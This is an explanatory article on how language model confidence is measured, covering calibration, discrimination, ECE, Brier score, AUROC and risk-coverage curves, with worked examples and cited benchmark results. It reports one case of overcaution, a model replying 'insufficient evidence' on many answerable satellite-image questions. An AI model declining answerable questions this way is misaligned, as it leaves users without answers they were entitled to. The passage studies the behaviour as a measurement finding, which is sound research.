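# Discrimination and calibration in language model confidence, and what abstention benchmarks measure

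## What does it mean for a language model to be confident?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by how likely it is to come next. Its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so it is hard to tell them apart from the prose. Researchers therefore look for a confidence score, which is any number that comes with an answer and should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Such a score can be good in two ways, and it can be good in one without being good in the other.

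Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer as either 96% or 94%. It states 96% on 60 answers, of which 50 are right, and 94% on the other 40, of which 10 are right. Both figures are too high, since only 83% of the first group and 25% of the second are right. But the two-point gap is still useful, because someone who trusted the answers at 96% and checked those at 94% by hand would catch 30 of the 40 errors.

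A model can report almost the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models four decades of satellite images and asked them how the land had changed and how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 1. The average confidence of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.94 when it was right and 0.90 when it was wrong. On questions that required it to map a change from the images, its average confidence was 0.91, but its accuracy was 66%.

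### Ranking and scale

*Discrimination* is how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 30 points from every figure in the example above would not change it. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

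Two models from the satellite test distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones equally well but report different levels of confidence. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the right one has the higher confidence about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gets the same 79%. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that confidence on right answers averaged 0.72 for Opus 5.5 and 0.89 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A user who accepted only answers with confidence of 0.9 or above would keep more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and about 2% of Opus 5.5's.

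The opposite case is a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every answer. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score. A user therefore couldn't use the scores to decide which answers to check.

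The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. On a short chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 97% of the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84%.

Language models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In a test of identifying the author of a text, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. On some tasks, the average confidence of some of the newest models is close to their accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a gap of at most 0.1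 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas an older model, Llama 4 Maverick, stated 87.5% confidence and scored 58.3%. A model whose average confidence matches its accuracy can still be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

Sometimes a model's confidence also fails to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing authors' ages, and three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, reported higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. DeepSeek V4's confidence hardly varied from its average of 88 out of 100, so it gave almost no information about whether a particular answer was right.

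Weather forecasters distinguished calibration from discrimination decades before anyone measured a language model's confidence. They call forecasts reliable if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and they use resolution to mean how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split a standard accuracy score along these lines in 1973, and *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls the corresponding components calibration and discrimination. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical methods can in principle always correct reliability afterwards, but that no such correction improves resolution. For example, a forecaster whose 90% days turn out wet 60% of the time can relabel them as 60% days, but relabelling doesn't help if the forecasts never separated wet days from dry ones.

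Pattern recognition researchers also distinguished calibration from discrimination. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) scored chat models on both, calling discrimination "failure prediction". They took the two measures from work on classifiers (programs that sort images or other inputs into categories) going back to at least 2015.

### Where the number comes from

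Researchers computed a classifier's confidence score from its internal numbers, usually taking the probability of the category it had picked. A language model also computes probabilities, at each step assigning one to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. If a question offers lettered options, the probability of "(B)" can serve as the confidence in option B. The probability of the most likely answer token is called the *maximum softmax probability*, after the softmax function, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities.

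Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were well calibrated on this score across many multiple-choice tests, as long as the model could see the lettered options before choosing. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A high token probability may also mean only that the wording is natural. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false claim in which every word fits the words around it.

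The simplest alternative is to ask the model for its *verbalized confidence*, a level that it states in its own text, such as "80%". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as possible only once models could write arbitrary text. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, which many commercial services do not provide. However, the stated level depends a good deal on how and when one asks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after solving a problem. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones no better than chance beforehand (AUROC 0.500) but quite well afterwards (0.791).

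The confidence numbers that models state tend to bunch together. The 2023 chat models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites an earlier result that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt just asks for a percentage. Sometimes the reply contains no number that a program can read, a problem that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured separately.

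A researcher can measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, without asking it to state a score. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and counts how many answers match. If seven samples out of ten name the same city, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Free-text answers can match even when they are worded differently, so the researcher needs a way to decide which ones do. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used another language model for this in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Drawing ten samples also takes roughly ten times as much computation as drawing one.

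The extra computation may produce a better ranking. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and a score taken from the model's internal states. All three had about the same average gap between confidence and accuracy, around four points, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The gaps come from somewhat different questions for each score, so they are not strictly comparable.

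Another method is to show the model an answer it has already given and ask whether that answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues posed this as a multiple-choice question with the options "True" and "False" and measured the probability the model assigned to "True"; "Yes" and "No" would also work. Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging answers written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability was mostly near 50%. Results on short-answer tasks improved when the model first saw five of its own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right.

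*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives reason to doubt that these four are readings of one quantity, some noisier than others. The models answered a question and stated a confidence before being told that they had to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability predicted both about equally well, and in the four models without a reasoning phase it separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

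In 2023, Tian and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had about half the calibration error of a score based on agreement among its sampled answers. Both findings can be right, because Tian compared how closely stated confidence and sample agreement matched accuracy, whereas Kumaran compared how well stated confidence and token probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones, mostly on newer models. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which score it refers to.

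### Right according to whom?

Judging any of these scores requires a label that marks the same answer right or wrong, and these labels are less reliable than they look. A grader that is too strict makes a well-calibrated model look overconfident. For example, an exact text match would mark "JFK" wrong if the key has "John F. Kennedy", so Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 decide whether an answer was equivalent to the key. Sánchez audited the automatic grader he had used in his own test of questions on financial documents and found that several of his conclusions depended on it. He also checked the 41 questions against their source documents and found that two were defective.

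If the score is about the question rather than one particular answer, researchers must also decide what counts as being able to answer it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) let a model try each question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, but required three correct attempts for multiple choice, where it is easy to guess correctly.

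### The stages of training

How a model came by its probabilities also matters, because each stage of training rewards something different.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The lower the probability it gave to the actual token, the larger the penalty. The best strategy is to match the frequencies in the text, so if a phrase continues in a certain way 70% of the time, the model should give that continuation a probability of 70%. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model on the same task, using a smaller collection of questions paired with replies worth imitating.

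*Preference training* uses judgements of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a separate model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model towards replies that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate model. Tian and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning objective rewards a model for putting its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs. This is a reason to expect calibration to get worse.

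*Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* replaces the judgement with a test, such as whether the final number is correct or the program runs. Yang and colleagues used it with an unusual target, rewarding their models for correctly predicting whether they could solve a question.

Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with models that had only been pretrained. Most people use models that have also gone through later stages of training, so the good calibration in the 2022 results does not automatically carry over to those models.

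### Two reasons to abstain

*Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know". One reason to abstain is that the question has no answer, because it rests on a false premise or the evidence does not exist. The other is that the question has an answer the model does not know.

Twelve of the satellite questions concern places and periods with too few clear images to support any conclusion, so the right reply is "insufficient evidence". Zhang and colleagues ran each question three times. GPT-6 Astra gave the right reply in all 36 runs on these twelve questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 5. But Astra also replied "insufficient evidence" in 39% of its runs on questions about what was on the ground, all of which have answers, usually after a couple of steps and without looking at an image. Astra declined 25 of these answerable questions in all three runs,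 and Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time.

Whether a model knows the answer to a question depends on the model and can change with training, whereas whether the question has an answer is the same for every model. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each model's abilities after training it to choose between solving a question and passing it on. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose to solve 82.4% of its mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, because it too often attempted questions it could not solve and passed on ones it could. It would have done slightly better by attempting every question.

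A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent does so because its developer trained it to, and it may well have the information. The refusal doesn't indicate whether its answer would have been correct. "I can't answer that" can be either a policy refusal or an admission of ignorance, and a grader who counts both as abstention will mistake policy refusals for uncertainty.

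## How are calibration and discrimination measured?

Researchers mostly measure calibration with a reliability diagram and expected calibration error (ECE), and discrimination with AUROC. The Brier score combines both in one number.

To compare these measures, suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A states a confidence of 0.60 on every answer. Model B states 0.99 on its six right answers and 0.95 on its four wrong ones. Model A is the constant-confidence case from the previous section. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Model B's confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones, but it is badly calibrated because every answer given 0.95 is wrong.

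### The reliability diagram and ECE

A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against stated confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and draws one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because confidence exceeds accuracy there. Model A has a single point on the diagonal, at (0.60, 0.60). Model B has one point close to the diagonal, at (0.99, 1.00), and one far below it, at (0.95, 0).

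ECE condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that are correct, and cₖ is their average confidence. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.60| = 0. If Model B's two confidence levels fall in separate bins, its ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.95| = 0.386.

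Because the formula uses absolute values, ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 172 questions from Spanish medical specialty exams, in Spanish and in English. On the English questions, GPT-6 Luna had an ECE of 0.062 and Microsoft-Decision-1 had 0.073, but GPT-6 Luna was underconfident and Microsoft-Decision-1 overconfident. The paper therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which was −0.062 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.073 for Microsoft-Decision-1. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in this difference. For Qwen3-8B on the Spanish questions, it was only −0.020, while the ECE was 0.112.

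ECE also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If Model B stated a confidence of 0.60 for every answer, its ECE would fall from 0.386 to 0.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer, cᵢ, and the outcome zᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

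A lower Brier score is better. Model A's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and Model B's is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.361. Model B scores worse than a model that states 0.5 confidence on every answer, which would score 0.25.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes the Brier score as a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that the expected score is best only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model's stated confidence is c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c = p. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that critics have faulted ECE for lacking this property.

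A poor Brier score can come from poor calibration, poor ranking or a hard set of questions, and the score alone doesn't show which. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that a score that mixes ranking with calibration is a poor guide when ranking is what matters. The example supports this, since Model A has the better Brier score even though its confidence doesn't rank its answers at all.

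### AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. With R right answers and E wrong ones there are R × E such pairs. Let W be the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence and T the number of ties. Then:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R × E)

The ten questions give 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. All 24 are ties for Model A, so its AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. Model B has higher confidence in the correct answer in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. The half credit for ties matters much more when a model uses few confidence levels. Without it, Model A's AUROC would be 0 if ties counted as failures and 1 if they counted as successes.

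AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

Applying a strictly increasing function g to the scores does not change AUROC. Consider a right answer with score s and a wrong one with score t. Because g is strictly increasing, g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, and g(s) = g(t) exactly when s = t. Wins therefore remain wins and ties remain ties, so W and T stay the same, and so does AUROC.

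A strictly increasing transformation of the confidences can change ECE. For example, squaring is strictly increasing between 0 and 1, and it turns Model A's confidence of 0.60 into 0.36. The AUROC stays at 0.5, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.24.

The proof needs g to be the same function for every question. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, point out that rescaling each group of questions separately can change the overall order. The proof also needs g to be strictly increasing. Rounding is not strictly increasing, because it can turn a win into a tie.

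Some studies rescale scores before measuring them, which can change ECE even when the model's stated confidence stays the same. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, compared methods whose scores lay on different scales, so they first rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1. This does not change AUROC. Applied to Model B, though, it would turn 0.95 into 0 and 0.99 into 1, and ECE would drop from 0.386 to 0. The researchers acknowledge that their ECE does not reflect calibration in actual use.

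### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy's decomposition separates the parts that the Brier score combines. Among answers with the same stated confidence c, let a be the share that is correct. The average squared error of these answers is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c², which equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the squared calibration gap at that confidence level. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which remains even if the stated confidence is exactly right.

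Now average over all levels. The variance of all the outcomes together is ā(1 − ā), where ā is the overall accuracy, and it equals the average variance within the levels plus the variance between them. Substituting this gives:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The Brier score equals *reliability* − *resolution* + *uncertainty*. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution increases as accuracy varies more across confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the proportion of correct answers. The equation is exact if each bin contains a single confidence level and approximate if the bins are wider.

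Both models have an uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model A's score splits into 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Model B's splits into 0.361 − 0.24 + 0.24. Model B's resolution of 0.24 is the highest possible at its accuracy, but its calibration error of 0.361 is very large.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
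| Model B | 0.386 | 1 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B, relabelled 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B, levels swapped | 0.426 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Relabelling Model B's confidence levels so that 0.99 becomes 1 and 0.95 becomes 0 reduces the reliability term to 0 and gives a Brier score of 0 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0. Model A has only one confidence level, and changing it to any value c gives a Brier score of (c − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is never below 0.24. The relabelling of Model B relies on hindsight because it uses the outcomes of the same ten questions. Recalibration methods, which a later section covers, have to learn the new labels from one set of questions and apply them to another.

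The last row of the table shows how resolution and AUROC can differ. The model gives 0.95 confidence on its right answers and 0.99 on its wrong ones. Its resolution is 0.24 because the two levels still fully separate right answers from wrong ones, but its AUROC is 0 because the wrong answers get the higher score. Relabelling could fix this model's confidence too, but only by reversing the order of its scores.

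Real models can resemble Model B. Madrid-García and colleagues also gave their models 52 diagnostic cases, each with a list of candidate diagnoses that included the correct one. Microsoft-Decision-1 chose correctly in 40.4% of them, with an average confidence of 0.730. Its ECE was 0.331, but its AUROC was 0.811. Either figure alone would be one-sided, so *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

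### ECE depends on the bins

Two studies can compute different ECEs from the same answers if they bin them differently. With ten bins of equal width, both of Model B's confidence levels fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.374 instead of 0.386. With twenty bins, 0.95 lies on an edge, and the result depends on which of the two neighbouring bins includes it. This matters in practice because models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. Madrid-García and colleagues specified that each bin includes its upper edge, since several of their models often gave probabilities that fell exactly on a bin edge. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 61.1% of the confidence figures from reasoning models were multiples of 5%, and the share was higher for the other models.

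The difference can be much larger when a bin is too wide. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, stating a confidence of 0.61 on the 600 it gets right and 0.59 on the 400 it gets wrong. With four equal-width bins, all the answers fall between 0.5 and 0.75, and the ECE is 0.002. Ten bins separate the answers at 0.6 and give an ECE of 0.47, which is the true value because every answer at 0.61 is right and every answer at 0.59 is wrong. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) observed this kind of underestimate in practice with 15 bins, a common choice.

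Narrow bins cause the opposite error. If Model A had stated ten slightly different figures around 0.60, and each fell in its own bin, every bin would be either 0% or 100% accurate. The ECE would be about 0.48, although the ten answers give no reason to doubt the model's calibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE is most biased for perfectly calibrated models. The bias also depends on accuracy. In tests of recalibrated neural networks, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that more accurate networks could have a lower or higher ECE depending on the number of bins.

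The 2020 study recommended bins that hold equal numbers of answers and introduced a method that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applied that method to language models. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classifier trained to estimate accuracy at each confidence level. Equal-sized bins are awkward for verbalized confidence. If half the answers state exactly 95%, ten equal bins have to split those answers arbitrarily. Using one bin for each stated level avoids this, provided each level has enough answers.

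### ECE can fall because accuracy rises

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a. Its ECE is |a − q|. If the model is overconfident, its ECE is q − a, which falls as accuracy rises even if its confidence stays the same. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) mentions the limitation that a model with very high accuracy can get a low ECE by being highly confident about everything.

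Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tried to remove this effect when comparing two models. One method uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. A third has each model judge both models' answers. They made 120 comparisons between larger and smaller models or between models with and without a reasoning phase. In about 72% of these, at least one method changed which model had the lower ECE. In about 21%, only the third method did, and judging another model's answers is a different task from judging one's own.

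These results are good evidence that a lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean more cautious confidence. The adjusted figures are harder to interpret as calibration. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always states 95%, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 70%. The first model is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE to 0.35, so the second model, at 0.10, appears better calibrated. Someone deciding how far to trust the first model's stated 95% needs the unadjusted ECE.

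### AUROC needs errors, and different scores

AUROC does not measure accuracy. A model that got one of ten questions right and gave that answer its highest confidence would have an AUROC of 1, the same as Model B. On the diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.872, but GPT-6 Luna chose the correct diagnosis 33 times and GPT-6 Sol 40 times. AURC and AUGRC, which the next section explains, depend on both ranking and accuracy.

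AUROC is also noisy when a model makes few errors. In the ten-question example, each of the four wrong answers appears in six of the 24 pairs. If Model B had stated 0.99 for one of them, that answer would have tied with all six right ones, and the AUROC would have dropped from 1 to 0.875.

More questions don't solve the problem if the model gets nearly all of them right. GPT-6 Luna answered 168 of the 172 exam questions correctly in each language. That makes 672 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer per language, but each of the four errors accounts for a quarter of them. Madrid-García and colleagues judged four errors per language too few to assess discrimination and gave no AUROC. They also gave none for GPT-6 Sol, which made one error in each language.

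They reported AUROC only when a model had at least five right and five wrong answers, but even then the estimate can be very uncertain. A small model called Laya got exactly five of the 52 diagnostic cases right. Its AUROC was 0.323, with a 95% interval from 0.031 to 0.729, so its confidence may have ranked wrong answers above right ones almost every time, or it may have ranked the answers fairly well. Another model, Clef, made twelve errors on the English exam questions, and its interval still ran from 0.641 to 0.915. To assess discrimination in a strong model, researchers need questions hard enough for it to get a fair number wrong. GPT-6 Luna made 19 errors on the diagnostic cases, and its interval was narrower, from 0.773 to 0.959.

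AUROC can also mislead when a model's confidences cluster at a few values. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 100% confidence on everything except ten of its wrong answers, where it states 90%. Those ten rank below all the right answers, and the other 30 wrong answers tie with the right ones, so the AUROC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Confidence perfectly separates those ten wrong answers from the right ones and provides no signal among the other 90 answers, but the AUROC could be misread as a weak signal across all 100.

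*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but the ranking came from the 3–13% of responses with less than the maximum confidence. The study concludes that a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs cannot be used to run a system. That seems right for a system meant to catch most errors, though a rare warning can still be useful if it is usually correct.

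### Pooling easy and hard questions

A model can get a high AUROC just by being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. Suppose it answers ten easy questions with a confidence of 0.9 each and gets nine right, then answers ten hard questions with a confidence of 0.3 each and gets one right. Within each set, right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the sets gives ten right and ten wrong answers, which form 100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 81 pairs, the same confidence in 18 and the lower confidence in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

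Pooling can also hide a good ranking. Suppose the model states 0.6 on its right answers and 0.5 on its one wrong answer in the easy set, but 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong in the hard set. The AUROC is 1 within each set but 0.19 when pooled, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard set, where all the scores are higher.

Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four tests. They compared 35 confidence methods in pairs. In 66 comparisons, one method had a higher AUROC than the other on each of the four tests but a lower AUROC on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every test. They do not claim that the mixtures that cause reversals are common in practice.

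The same problem arises within a single test if a model attempts each question several times. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

"Within" refers to pairs of attempts at the same question, "between" refers to pairs from different questions, and λ is the share of pairs that are within-question. A score that depends only on the question ties on every within-question pair, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. This has little effect on its pooled AUROC because λ is usually tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of pairs on average came from different questions, and a score based on the model's raw token outputs had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 within questions.

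*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested ways of predicting whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would fail. A predictor that used only the task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.9454 but a within-task AUROC of 0.5000.

Someone choosing the best of several attempts at one question needs the within-question AUROC. For deciding which questions a model should leave unanswered, it helps to know which questions are hard, and with one attempt per question there are no within-question pairs to compare. Ghinassi and colleagues summarize their results across tests by averaging the AUROCs on four subsets instead of computing one pooled AUROC. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider such an average appropriate if users will rank answers only within each task. If one threshold is to cover every task, the pooled AUROC is the relevant one, but only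 if it is computed on a mix of questions like the one the model will be given in use.

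## How does a confidence score become a decision to answer or abstain?

In *selective prediction*, a predictor produces an answer, and the system shows it only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system abstains.

In 1957, Chi-Keung Chow studied when a character recognition system should answer and when it should abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that in his 1970 version of the problem, a wrong answer and an abstention each have their own penalty, and the best rule is the one with the lowest expected penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) instead described the trade-off using *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither quantity requires setting penalties. A system that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 4 of them wrong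 has a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 10%.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage. It lowers selective risk too, but only if the score tends to put right answers above wrong ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. You draw one by sorting the answers from most to least confident, adding them one at a time and recalculating the selective risk after each.

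In the ten-question example, Model B states 0.99 on its six right answers and 0.95 on its four wrong ones. In order of confidence, the first six answers are all right, so selective risk stays at 0 up to 60% coverage. The seventh answer is wrong, which raises the risk to 1/7, or 0.14. The risk then rises to 0.25, 0.33 and finally 0.40 as the model answers the last three questions.

Model A gives a confidence of 0.60 for every answer, so a threshold either accepts all ten answers or rejects them all. Answering only some of the questions would mean choosing them at random, which gives an expected selective risk of 0.4 at any coverage, so Model A's curve is flat. The two curves meet at full coverage, where selective risk equals the overall error rate.

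Real curves usually lie between these two. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-focused Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions. The confidence score was the gap between the model's scores for its top two options. The table gives each model's selective risk when it answers all the questions, and when it answers only the 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% with the highest confidence scores.

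| | AUROC | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.734 | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.308 | 0.217 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.646 | 0.570 | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.443 | 0.354 |
| Jais, English | 0.600 | 0.631 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.551 | 0.448 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.579 | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.634 | 0.543 |

On the English questions, Qwen got 43.9% wrong overall but only 9.8% wrong in the fifth it was most confident about. Jais still got 44.8% wrong in its most confident fifth. The Arabic questions are not translations of the English ones, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to language.

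Qwen's ranking was useful, but its probabilities made that hard to see. It gave its chosen option a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions, and only 65.6% of those answers were right. Someone who set the threshold at 0.99, expecting about 1% of the answers to be wrong, would have found 34% wrong.

### One number for the whole curve

*AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. In the example, which has ten possible levels of coverage, AURC is 0.4 for Model A and 0.113 for Model B. In the medical study, it ranged from 0.249 for Qwen in English to 0.616 for Jais in Arabic.

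Model B's ranking is perfect, so its AURC of 0.113 comes entirely from its 60% accuracy. *Excess AURC* subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the same accuracy, which leaves 0 for Model B and 0.287 for Model A. It was meant to measure ranking alone, but it still depends on accuracy. On a large set of questions, a model with random confidence has an excess AURC of about 0.31 if it is right 60% of the time and about 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, although random confidence is equally useless in both cases.

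Traub and colleagues' more basic objection is that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. If the most confident answer is wrong, it counts towards the selective risk at every coverage, and at low coverage it is one of very few answers. Among ten answers ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.293 to AURC, one in second place 0.193 and one in last place 0.010. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights for large samples. An error has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of all answers with lower confidence, and the average weight is 1. An error at the median confidence therefore has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3 and one at the 99th percentile 4.6.

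These weights can give a worse system a better score. Suppose Models C and D each answer ten questions. Model C gets two wrong, its most and least confident answers. Model D gets three wrong, its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident. Model C is more accurate (80% against 70%) and ranks its answers better (AUROC 0.50 against 0.43), but Model D has the better (lower) AURC, 0.259 against 0.303.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard image classification test. Of two methods, the one with higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC, mainly because of four confident errors out of 446. The most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may also magnify labeling mistakes.

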